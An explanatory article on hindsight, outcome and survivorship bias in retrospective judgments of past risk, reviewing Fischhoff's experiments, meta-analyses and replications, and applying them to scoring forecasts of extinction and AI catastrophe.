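# Hindsight bias, outcome bias and survivorship in retrospective judgments of past risk

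## What it means to judge a past risk

To judge a past risk is to estimate how likely an event was before anyone knew whether it would happen. Courts do this when they ask whether a railway should have expected a derailment, and historians do it when they ask how close the Cold War came to a nuclear exchange. Such estimates are very hard to check. *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), gives the example of thermonuclear war during the 1960s. Nobody can disprove a claim that there was no chance of such a war, or a 7% chance, or a 98.6% chance. According to Fischhoff, "the only wrong estimate is that it was 100% likely".

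A judge can estimate the probability of an event that recurs under the same conditions by counting outcomes. Fischhoff imagines someone who has seen four identical colonial wars, of which one side won two. If this judge learns that the same side has won a fifth such war, they can properly raise their estimate of its chance of winning above 50%. But the 1960s happened only once, so no one can count outcomes across identical decades. Fischhoff concludes that a unique event has no unequivocal probability.

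### Why extinction forecasts need a later judge

Forecasters usually find out how good they are by stating a probability, waiting to see whether the event happens, and using a scoring rule to measure how far off they were. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. One score means little, but over hundreds of questions careful forecasters get better scores than careless ones.

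This arrangement fails for human extinction, because no forecaster would survive to be scored if the answer were "yes". A user called jzima opened one such question, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2017. About 1,800 people have answered it, their combined forecast is 1%, and it resolves in January 2100. In every future where scores still exist, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% will score better by entering the lowest figure allowed than by entering 10%. A Metaculus user, half in jest, recommended this as the optimal strategy. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the remark and suggests that a number of forecasters act on it.

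Prediction markets do not help estimate the risk of human extinction. Polymarket and Kalshi, two large prediction markets, list no question on it. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, suggests a likely reason, which is that anyone could buy "No" without being proved wrong, because nobody would survive extinction to settle the bet. The post also shows that if extinction would cancel a bet, the break-even price is the probability of the event given that extinction does not occur. A bet on extinction itself therefore has a break-even price of zero, however high the risk is.

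One way round this is to pay the pessimist in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. On Econlib (2017), Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which his $100 would have doubled by 2030 anyway. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. The question is fair, because the terms of a prepaid bet depend on both parties' views about interest and credit as well as about the end of the world.

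Betting would correct only some of the bettors, even if the catastrophe left survivors and a working market. According to *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, people who greatly overestimate such a risk can expect to lose their money gradually, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. The post proposes betting on near misses instead, because they recur. A near miss is an episode that could have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by luck. Some forecasting sites leave such long-range questions unscored. In 2022, Good Judgment Open's question *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* carried a notice that forecasts might be evaluated in later years but "will not be scored".

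When a forecast cannot be scored against the event itself, it can perhaps be scored against other people's forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a method called reciprocal scoring. Tournament organisers randomly divide forecasters with good records into teams, and each team predicts another team's median answer. Feedback then takes days instead of decades. Karger and colleagues regard reciprocal scoring as a silver standard, to be treated more warily than the gold standard of real outcomes.

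In a large 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants also predicted each other's answers. Among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-run questions, the 20% who were best at predicting others' answers put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the 20% who were worst put it at 7%. Among subject experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the good predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. A simpler explanation, at least for the superforecasters, is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those who hold a common view will predict others well without understanding anybody's argument.

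Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replaced the rival team with a better-informed successor. Forecasters in their market report one at a time, and each sees all earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns more the more their report improved on the previous one, measured against the final report. That report stands in for the truth because the final forecaster has seen the most. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, assuming that participants are rational, start from shared beliefs and hold private information that is independent across participants once the true answer is given.

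A retrospective panel, a group that judges at a later date how large an earlier risk was, applies this idea after the danger has passed. A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has set one up in *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*. Under the market's rules, the user will ask philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences then available what probability it was correct, in 2023, to give to the claim that AI would cause extinction or something worse before 2075. The panel would know much that nobody knew in 2023. It would also know that humanity had survived, whereas the last forecaster in the market that Srinivasan and colleagues designed does not yet know the outcome.

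### Chance, warranted probability and the numbers people gave

A panel asked to judge a past risk first needs to know which quantity to estimate. "The past risk" can mean at least three different quantities, and an example with a pair of dice is enough to show how they differ.

Suppose a box holds two dice that look the same. One is fair and shows a six one time in six. The other is loaded and shows a six half the time. A player who knows all this draws a die blindly and throws it once, having agreed to lose everything she owns if it shows a six. She has not thought much about the box, and she tells a friend that her risk is one in six. The die shows a four. Afterwards a laboratory tests it and finds that it was the loaded one.

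- The *chance* of a six was 1/2. Chance is the probability that the state of the world fixed at the time, whether or not anyone knew it, and the weight inside the die fixed this one.
- The *warranted probability* was 1/3. This is the probability that the available evidence supported, and the player's evidence was an even split between the two dice: ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1/2 = 1/3.
- The probability that she actually *gave* was 1/6.

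All of these are correct answers to "how great was the risk?", though the largest is three times the smallest. Someone deciding whether to throw the same die again needs the chance, but judging whether the player was foolish requires the warranted probability. It is fair to criticize her for saying one in six when she had reason to say one in three. It would be unfair to criticize her for not knowing it was one in two, because nobody had yet run the test that would have shown this.

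Disputes about real decisions often involve judging them by evidence that appeared only later. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe a malpractice suit over a tumour that a doctor missed on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray with an unmistakable growth, testifies that the first should have spotted it. Although the later image is useful for treating the patient now, it is a poor guide to what the earlier image supported. In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden describes a juror who must judge what probability of a derailment on a dangerous stretch of track was warranted by the evidence available at the time.

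If people's probabilities were recorded at the time, we can look them up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Only fools avoid hindsight bias* rejects the idea that we have some "real" opinion behind our stated probabilities, which we can access only imperfectly. If we gave a number honestly, that was our probability. If we later find that we misread the old evidence, that changes the probability we now think the evidence supported, but not the number we gave.

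Nobody can rerun the 1960s to measure the chance of a war, as one can reroll dice. A strict determinist would say that the chance of any war that did not occur was always zero. Fischhoff distinguishes this consciously held philosophical position from "creeping determinism", his term for the tendency to perceive a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable. The determinist need not be mistaken, since she can hold that the chance of war was zero and still agree that the evidence at the time warranted serious alarm. The warranted probability also depends on what evidence a person has. A newspaper reader and an official with access to secret files could have been justified in assigning quite different probabilities on the same day.

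The wording of a panel's question therefore matters. Asking what probability it was "correct to assign" in 2023 points to the warranted probability. A second question, Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign*, comes closer to the chance. In 2100, its experts are to estimate a Beta distribution for the probability that humanity would survive from the start of 2024 to the start of 2100. This distribution is a curve over the possible values of an unknown probability. Its shape depends on two parameters, alpha and beta, which behave roughly like counts of successes and failures, and its average is alpha divided by their sum. Because the experts will have seen one success, humanity's survival, the rules subtract one from their alpha. An answer of 9 and 1, which implies a 90% probability of survival, would become 8 and 1, or about 89%. The author compares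 this to estimating a coin's bias after it has landed heads once, then removing that head from the count.

The subtraction is right only if the experts gave their own survival exactly the weight of one success. If they see survival as more likely in hindsight than the evidence supports, the subtraction leaves that excess in their answer.

### Hindsight bias, outcome bias and survivorship bias

Psychologists call knowledge of how an event turned out *outcome knowledge*. A *foresight judgment* is a probability estimated without that knowledge, while a *hindsight judgment* is an estimate, made with it, of how probable an outcome was beforehand. The two should agree when both estimate what the same evidence supported.

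**Hindsight bias** is the tendency to see an outcome as having been more likely or foreseeable once it is known. In an example from Roese and Vohs, a voter who gave Barack Obama about a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008 decides after his victory that the chance in August was at least 80%.

**Outcome bias** is the tendency to rate a decision differently depending on its result, even when the decision maker had the same information. If two players draw from the box of dice on identical terms and only one throws a six, an observer who calls only that player reckless shows outcome bias.

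**Survivorship bias** is the error of treating the cases that survived a filter as typical of all cases. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) repeats the textbook example, in which investigators studying damaged aircraft see only the kinds of damage that still allow a plane to return.

Hindsight bias distorts the estimate of how probable an outcome was, outcome bias distorts the evaluation of a decision, and survivorship bias distorts the set of cases available to judge. The first two are easy to confuse, since a person who comes to think that an accident was likely will usually also think worse of whoever risked it. Courts have reason to separate them. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, distinguishes an outcome's bearing on the earlier probability from its bearing on the quality of the decision, and criticizes courts for handling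 both haphazardly. Survivorship bias can arise even when every available case is judged correctly. An engineer could assess every returning aircraft perfectly and still be wrong about the whole fleet. Extinction would remove the judges along with the cases, so a panel can meet only in a surviving world, a course of history in which the catastrophe did not destroy the people who would judge it.

Hindsight bias can also affect judgments of past risk in each of its three meanings. Roese and Vohs distinguish misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen") from believing that the event was inevitable ("It had to happen") and from believing that one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Misremembering distorts the record of the probability people gave, and believing that the event was inevitable leads them to overestimate its chance. Believing that one could have foreseen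 the event bears loosely on the warranted probability, since it concerns one's own abilities more than the evidence.

Most stock examples of hindsight bias involve something that did happen, such as a tumour, a derailment or an election victory, and the bias raises the remembered probability of that event. For a danger that people survived, the known outcome is safety, so hindsight bias would make safety look more assured than it was and lower the remembered risk. Fischhoff's experiments provide slight evidence of this. Students read short accounts of real events with four possible endings. Those who had been told an ending judged 11.5% of the other endings to have been impossible, compared with 8.0% among students who had been told none. The accounts concerned a colonial campaign, a near-riot and two therapy patients, all far smaller in scale than a nuclear war.

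One commenter on the Manifold question about 2023 predicts that "the hindsight bias will be enormous". If that is right, the experts of 2100 will name too low a figure. Another commenter replies that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban missile crisis without such an enormous bias.

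## Hindsight bias: the experiments and the size of the effect

Psychologists have measured hindsight bias since the early 1970s. Telling people how an event ended usually raises their estimates of how likely that ending was, often by around ten percentage points. Some experiments have found twice that, and one large replication of a classic experiment found almost no effect. An "enormous" hindsight bias in 2100 would be far larger than the average laboratory result.

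### Fischhoff's first experiment

For his first experiment, Fischhoff needed events that students could reason about without knowing how they had ended. One was the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. Students read a passage of about 150 words from a history book, with details that favored each side. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and suited to raiding in the mountains. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains against enemies who ran away, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and their officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

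Fischhoff randomly divided the readers into five groups. One group read only the passage, while each of the other four also read a final sentence that presented a different one of the four possible endings as true. The British won, so three of those four groups received a false ending. All five groups then estimated how probable each ending had been based on the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100%.

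| Ending | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate after reading that this ending occurred | Factor by which the odds rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

The last column uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, so their odds were 33.8/66.2, or about 0.51. Students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%, so their odds were 57.2/42.8, or about 1.34. Dividing 1.34 by 0.51 gives 2.6. The extra sentence reporting the victory affected readers about as much as evidence that was 2.6 times as likely to appear before a British victory as before any other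 outcome.

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment on four events, with 24 endings in all. For every ending, the students who had read that it occurred gave it a higher average probability than the students who had read no ending. The rises ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 points and averaged 10.8. The largest was for the British victory, which makes it the least typical example of the 24. To save space, Fischhoff printed the figures for only 16 of the endings. Those 16 rises average 13.5 points, so the eight he left out must have averaged about 5.4. Two of the events therefore produced much weaker effects when he gave them to a second set of students.

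Reporting an ending multiplied the odds students gave it by 1.96 on average, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5. The largest increase was for an ending to a near-riot in Atlanta, whose judged probability rose from 11.2% to 30.6%. The less likely an ending had seemed to the uninformed students, the more the report generally multiplied its odds. Some of that pattern may be an artefact, because the uninformed students' average is also the baseline for the factor. If that average was too low by chance, the ending would look unlikely and its factor would look large.

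Near 0% or 100%, odds measure the effect better than percentage points do. An outcome that people thought 95% likely cannot gain 10.8 points, but doubling its odds raises it to about 97.4%. That calculation is tentative, because the uninformed students' average estimates in these experiments ranged only from 6.3% to 44.0%. Fischhoff did not test an outcome that people already considered nearly certain, as many people would consider humanity's survival of a given decade.

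Only 2.1% of the informed students treated the ending as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%, though slightly over 70% gave it a higher probability than the uninformed average. They also read the passage differently. Fischhoff had students rate how relevant each fact was to the outcome on a seven-point scale. The remark about officers learning caution averaged 4.28 among students given no ending, 5.78 among those told of a British victory and 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory.

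### Asking people to ignore the ending

A student in the first experiment could defend a higher figure by saying that the ending had taught them something about the war. In his next two experiments, Fischhoff avoided the question of whether this defence works by asking about things the ending had no bearing on.

In Experiment 2, 80 statistics students read about the four events, each with a reported ending, and had to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". The ending should not have affected their answers, but they gave it a higher probability than the uninformed students did in 13 of 16 cases. The average difference was 9.2 points, which Fischhoff found was not statistically different from the 10.8 points in the first experiment. Either the students did not notice the ending's influence or they noticed it and could not undo it.

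In Experiment 2, the Gurkha passage produced almost no hindsight bias. Students who had read that the British won, and who tried to ignore it, put the probability of a British victory at 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among those who had never read an ending. The average shift across the war's four endings was about one percentage point, compared with nearly 12 for the other three events. Fischhoff could find no explanation except sampling error. The experiment is also weaker because he reused the uninformed group's figures from Experiment 1 instead of testing a new group.

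In Experiment 3, Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the ending, had answered. Some of the 94 read an ending first, and they gave higher figures than the rest in 14 of 16 cases, by 8.7 points on average. A court does something similar when it asks what a doctor ought to have seen. The students seem to have relied on their own impressions, since uninformed students' guesses about others differed from uninformed students' own estimates by only 3.5 points on average.

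### What people remembered predicting about Nixon

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, used real forecasts that could be checked, which the experiments above lacked. On 20 February 1972, the eve of President Nixon's visit to China, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or announcing that the trip had been a success. They did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union later that year, with possible outcomes such as an agreement on a joint space programme.

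Some time after each trip, Fischhoff and Beyth asked the same students, without warning, to fill in the questionnaire again with the numbers they had given before. Students who had forgotten a number were to give the one they would have given at the time. The items were in a new order so that students could not rely on remembering, for example, that the last three answers had been zeros. After the students had finished, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them which of the events they believed had happened.

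For each student, the researchers counted how many remembered numbers had moved towards the outcome and how many had moved away from it. Without bias, movement towards the outcome should predominate in about half of the students who showed a predominant direction. It predominated in about two-thirds of students. The share was about three-quarters for events that students believed had happened and 57% for events that they believed had not happened. The 57% is too close to half to rule out chance.

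The bias seemed to grow with time. After two weeks, 67% of students showed it for events they believed had happened, and after three to six months 84% did, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Members of a retrospective panel might be looking back over decades, much longer than the students were.

The direction of the distortion is clearer from this study than its size. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical remembered number for each original number. On those lines, a student who had originally said 40% would remember saying about 69% if the event had happened and about 32% if it had not. Some of that gap may come from ordinary forgetting. Someone who has forgotten their number and estimates it again will tend to land near what most people said, and most people had given higher numbers to the things that then happened. But this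 kind of forgetting would lower roughly as many answers as it raised, so it cannot easily explain why so many more students moved towards the outcome than away from it.

Writing a forecast down seems to have done little to reduce the bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked 64 students who had made no forecasts what they would have said on the eve of the trip. Their answers showed much the same bias when compared with the other students' typical forecasts. However, the study lost many participants. Only 53% of those who made forecasts were in class for the second questionnaire, and not all the absentees returned the copy they received by post.

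This made the past look less surprising than it had been. Students believed that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had. Fischhoff and Beyth describe how this could keep people from learning from surprises. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance might remember, after it happens, having given it 50%. If they then resolve to be ready for anything with a 50% chance, they will be just as unprepared for the next surprise to which they give 30%.

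### The memory design and the hypothetical design

The Nixon study used the *memory design*, in which people make an estimate, learn the answer and then try to recall their estimate. Fischhoff's second and third experiments used the *hypothetical design*, in which people who already know the outcome say what they or others would have estimated without knowing it. Researchers compare these answers with the estimates of people who do not know the outcome.

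The memory design lets a researcher show that a particular person misremembered their estimate, because the original is on record. However, someone must have collected the estimates before the event. People who remember their estimate exactly will show no bias, whatever they now think of the event's likelihood. Researchers also need events that turned out in different ways, or a group that never learns the outcome, to separate the influence of the outcome from forgetting.

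The hypothetical design works for events that nobody forecast, and it lets a researcher assign outcomes at random, including false ones. But it shows only that one group's average differs from another's. If an informed reader gives a British victory 57%, nobody can show that she is wrong about what she would have said without knowing the outcome, because some uninformed readers would have said 57% too. The same will be true of members of a later panel who never wrote down a probability for AI catastrophe. Nobody will be able to identify their individual errors, and only a comparison with forecasts from the time could show that the panel's estimates as a whole had shifted.

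Answers in the hypothetical design also depend on how people understand the question. In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 58.85% when told to judge in hindsight. When the same people were then told to judge as if in foresight, their average fell to 49.22%. The gap was about the same for people who answered in the opposite order. These participants could apparently set the outcome aside when clearly told to, whereas the students in Fischhoff's second experiment mostly could not. Some of what researchers have counted as hindsight bias may therefore be a sensible answer to a different question about how likely the outcome looks given everything one now knows.

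The components of hindsight bias that Roese and Vohs distinguished do not always shift in the same direction. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome by 7.2 points, but they rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before it happened. Whether a study finds hindsight bias or the reverse can therefore depend on which component it measures.

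### The average effect

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled the results of 122 studies in a meta-analysis. They found an overall effect of r = .17, which they called small. Here r is the correlation between knowing the outcome and the probability that a person gives. Its square is about 0.03, so knowing the outcome accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

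Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a mean effect of d = .39. This means that the average answers of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't differed by .39 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the usual spread of answers within a group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who knew the outcome would give the higher figure about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The shift in percentage points depends on how widely people's answers vary. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it would be about eight points.

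The pooled effect hardly changed between the 1991 and 2004 meta-analyses, since a correlation of .17 corresponds to a d of about .35 for two groups of equal size. It is less certain how much an effect of this size changes decisions. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the share of people who might decide differently because of it could be as low as zero. Their estimate of the maximum share ranged from 7% to 27%, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome people learned about.

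Neither meta-analysis drew its average mainly from judgments of historical danger. Many of the studies used almanac questions, general-knowledge questions with a definite answer. In an example from an overview by Blank and colleagues, people who had learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia and not China misremembered how confident they had been about it beforehand. Both meta-analyses found larger effects with almanac questions than with other material, and Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects with neutral outcomes than with good or bad ones. Near-wars and escapes from extinction are real events that nobody is neutral about, so this evidence suggests that d = .39 is on the high side for them. But if the trend in the Nixon study is genuine, the longer delay would make the effect larger.

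Guilbault and colleagues gave a narrow 95% confidence interval for their average, .36 to .42, but it does not account for studies missing from their sample. Only 12 of their 95 studies were unpublished. If researchers who found no hindsight bias tended not to publish their results, the true average is lower, and pooling more published studies would not reveal this.

### Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments

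Most of the pooled studies looked for hindsight bias in new material and new settings, and few researchers have simply repeated Fischhoff's experiments. FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, keeps an atlas of replication attempts. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?*, the underlying database holds over 2,100 pairs of original studies and replications. For the 1975 paper, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication and two failed ones.

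In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) successfully replicated Experiment 2, in which people try to ignore the outcome they have been told. With 890 participants, they found a mean effect of d = 0.60, 50% larger than the average in the 2004 meta-analysis. In a second study, with 608 participants, they repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff on judgments about the future. The mean effect in that study was d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

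Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, repeated Fischhoff's Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before they collected the data. They found no significant difference between people who knew an outcome and people who did not. The combined effect across all comparisons was d = 0.12, and they concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly.

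The printed confidence interval for that figure runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which is not symmetric around 0.12, so there may be a misprint. A symmetric interval with the same upper limit would start at −0.13 and therefore include zero, which the printed interval excludes. In either case, the upper limit is well below the 0.60 that Chen and colleagues found, so the two results disagree.

The atlas's other failure is a 2024 study by Pinto. Like Seda and colleagues, Pinto extended Fischhoff's experiment to symptoms of depression, and the sentence the atlas quotes from Pinto's study is almost identical to one in Seda and colleagues' summary. The two studies may well describe the same or overlapping data. If so, the record is one success and one failure, and the success had twice as many participants.

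One possible explanation for the split is the size of the groups. Testing a single passage with four endings requires five groups, so 431 people make groups of about 86. A comparison between two groups of that size would detect a true effect of 0.60 nearly every time but miss one of 0.39 about a quarter of the time. If the real effect is close to the meta-analytic average, we should therefore expect a few comparisons to miss it. But sample size alone does not explain a combined estimate as low as 0.12.

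The material may matter more. Fischhoff's results varied considerably from one event to another, and in Experiment 2 the Gurkha passage produced an average shift of about one point. A replication that relied heavily on that passage would have been trying to reproduce an effect that was barely present in 1975. His students in Experiment 2 also read everything in Hebrew, and a colonial war or an American riot may have meant something different to them than to Brazilian readers fifty years later. Translation can change how evenly a passage supports its possible endings. The manipulation is also only one sentence, which a hurried participant can skim past. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so these explanations remain guesses.

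Fischhoff's original results may also overstate the effect. Of the 24 comparisons in his first experiment, 22 were individually statistically significant. With about 20 students per group, an effect of d = .39 would reach significance only about one time in four. Either his materials and students produced an unusually large effect, or chance inflated the results.

More recent work with new material supports a moderate effect, at least for some outcomes. Bleske-Rechek, Gunseor and Nguyen (2023), in *I "Knew" They Wouldn't Last*, gave 181 students and 334 other adults a description of a dating couple with mixed prospects. Some then read that six months later the couple had broken up, some that they were still together, and some read nothing further. Participants rated the outcome they expected, or would have expected, on an 11-point scale from broken up to still together. News of a breakup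 lowered the average rating from 6.66 to 5.43 among students (d = 0.53) and from 6.46 to 4.99 among the other adults (d = 0.61). News that the couple were still together raised it only slightly, and in both samples the rise could have been due to chance.

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, and that other disciplines have implicated it in problems from patent evaluation to safety engineering. His main worry is still the one from the Nixon study, that people who see the past as unsurprising will be unprepared for the many surprises ahead.

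Other specialists have become more doubtful. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues questioned 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences. If hindsight bias affects scientists' views of their own results, those who had not preregistered their predictions should have found their results more expected in retrospect. The correlation between preregistration and expectedness was −.01. Blank and colleagues, who had not anticipated this, concluded that "the generality of the hindsight bias phenomenon has been overestimated". Their study is weak evidence about the 1975 effect, because it relied on self-reports and did not compare recalled predictions with the originals. But it counts against assuming that the bias must appear whenever someone looks back on a known result. So do the experiments with Gurkhas, presidents and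 couples, because the effect within a single study could be large for one outcome and close to zero for another.

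## Why outcome knowledge is hard to set aside, and what helps

Knowing how an event ended can change what people remember predicting, how likely they think the event was, and how well they think they could have predicted it. These changes have partly different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others. Telling people to ignore the outcome mostly fails. Asking them to explain how things could have turned out differently has worked best, though it only reduces the bias.

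### Three components that can come apart

*Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (Giroux, Derksen and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a woman called Lisa. Early in the pandemic, she guessed that 20,000 Americans would die from the disease. After more than 900,000 had died, she says that she always expected at least 100,000, which is *memory distortion*. If she says that a pandemic had to come because people travel so much, that is a claim of *inevitability*, and if she says that she knew all along that the virus would spread everywhere, that is a claim of *foreseeability*.

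Lisa can make any one of these claims without the others. She might find her old guess, admit it was far too low, and still believe both that the pandemic was bound to happen and that she could never have seen it coming. In *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, Blank and Nestler found this combination of beliefs among 101 people questioned online about Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympic Games.

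Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, looked for the same separation in judgments of political elections. In three studies, memory distortion and foreseeability usually shifted by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions. People who showed more of one did not tend to show more of the other. A fourth study found a similar separation between memory distortion and inevitability.

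Giroux and colleagues used the COVID-19 pandemic to test all three components of hindsight bias. In the summer of 2020, they asked Canadians and Americans to estimate future COVID-19 cases and deaths in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, they showed participants the current figures and asked them to recall their original estimates. The 175 people in the analysis recalled estimates that were closer to the true figures than their original ones, an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Ratings of how foreseeable the pandemic had been barely rose, from −1.21 to −1.04 on a scale from −3.5 to 3.5, and ratings of its inevitability did not change detectably.

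Memory distortion was also almost unrelated to changes in the other two components, with correlations of −.14 and .05. Noise in the rating scales would have weakened any correlation, but two perfectly linked components could still have shown one of about .6. A programming error showed every participant the true figure for every question, so there is no way to tell how far memories would have drifted without those figures. Participants also first rated foreseeability and inevitability after the pandemic had begun, when much of any shift might already have happened.

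The components may still influence each other. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who are convinced they foresaw an event will tend to think it was inevitable, but that people can think an event was inevitable without believing they foresaw it. They describe the evidence for this as sparse.

### Forgotten forecasts and written records

When people cannot retrieve an old estimate, they work out a new one and report it as the old one. According to Kreis (2025), in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, learning the answer could bias recall by making the original estimate harder to retrieve or by influencing the reconstructed one. Reconstruction seems to be the main source of the bias.

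People quickly forget their own estimates. In *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate the sugar content of 32 foods and then to repeat their estimates later in the same session, which typically took 18 minutes. Participants who learned nothing about food in between reproduced about 40% of their estimates exactly, compared with 33% to 35% for those who saw real sugar contents. Even without new information, then, participants had to reconstruct well over half of their answers, and seeing the real values raised that share by only four to seven percentage points.

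One remedy is to make the original estimate more memorable. Roese and Vohs cite 1988 work by Hell and colleagues to support the idea that people who process a question and their answer more thoroughly recall the answer better, which leaves less room for bias. A written record is more dependable because it doesn't rely on memory, but it only helps if someone consults it. The students in the Nixon study had written down their forecasts but had to recall them without looking at what they had written.

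A record of a forecast corrects memory distortion, but it does not show whether the evidence supported the forecast. If Lisa finds a note from early 2020 that reads "20,000 deaths", she knows what she expected, but not whether that was reasonable. She can also still say that 900,000 deaths were inevitable. Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether looking up an old forecast changes either of the other two components of hindsight bias.

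Forecasters could record their evidence and reasons beside each estimate so that a later judge could examine the same material. The judge would still know the outcome, though, and being told an outcome changed which facts in the Gurkha passage seemed relevant to the students in Fischhoff's study.

### Learning that rewrites old estimates

People reconstruct old estimates from what they know now, which includes the outcome and whatever else they have learned since. Psychologists call this *knowledge updating*, and it contributes mainly to memory distortion.

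In one form of updating, learning an outcome brings to mind the facts that fit it but not the others. Roese and Vohs describe a 1999 study by Carli in which people read about a romantic encounter that, for some of them, ended in rape. A week later, those readers misremembered earlier details in ways that fit the ending, while the others remembered something closer to a typical date.

People can also update their sense of scale. Someone who learns the populations of a few dozen countries can then make better guesses about other countries. Gross, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge updating in real-world estimation*, argued that this improvement and hindsight bias have a common source. In their first experiment, people estimated populations, saw the true figures and then tried to recall their estimates. Their recollections shifted towards the true figures, and their estimates for other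 countries improved.

That result alone does not show that learning caused the bias. The bias could instead come from *anchoring*, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their next answer towards it. If anchoring were responsible, the number should have an effect whatever it refers to. If learning were responsible, facts about *other* countries should distort people's memories of their original estimates, but the right numbers with an irrelevant label should not.

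The second experiment by Gross and colleagues tested both predictions. One group saw the true populations of the countries whose populations they had estimated, one saw the populations of different countries, and one saw the right numbers presented as film budgets. A control group saw no such numbers. Only the first two groups showed hindsight bias. People in the second group had learned nothing about the countries in their estimates, but they still remembered those estimates as more accurate than they had been.

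Few people have much feel for national populations, so Kreis, Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sugar content of food. After exclusions, they had 300 participants in four groups. For one group, the sugar values were relabelled, this time as the longitudes of European cities. A participant who had been asked about a kiwi containing 8 grams of sugar might see that Basel lies at longitude 8. Everyone then tried to recall their original estimates and made estimates for 32 new foods. Kreis reports how the average distance from the truth, in grams, changed from the original estimates.

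| What participants saw before recalling their estimates | Change in error when recalling old estimates | Change in error for new foods |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar content of the same foods | −2.88 | −6.59 |
| Sugar content of other foods | −2.25 | −3.71 |
| The same numbers, labelled as longitudes | +0.87 | +0.52 |
| An unrelated text | +1.10 | −0.92 |

A negative figure means the answers moved closer to the truth. The data strongly supported a real change in all four cells of the top two rows, and favoured no change in the bottom two rows. Learning the sugar content of a plum distorted memories of estimates about a kiwi nearly as much as learning the kiwi's own sugar content did. The recall figures leave out estimates that participants reproduced exactly, so the average shift across all answers was roughly a third smaller.

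The bias was largest where people's initial estimates were least accurate. In the group that saw the true answers, initial estimates for drinks were off by about 20 grams, and the recalled estimates moved 5.1 grams towards the truth. For oils and fats, the initial error was about 7 grams and the shift was 1.9 grams. In both cases, the shift was about a quarter of the initial error.

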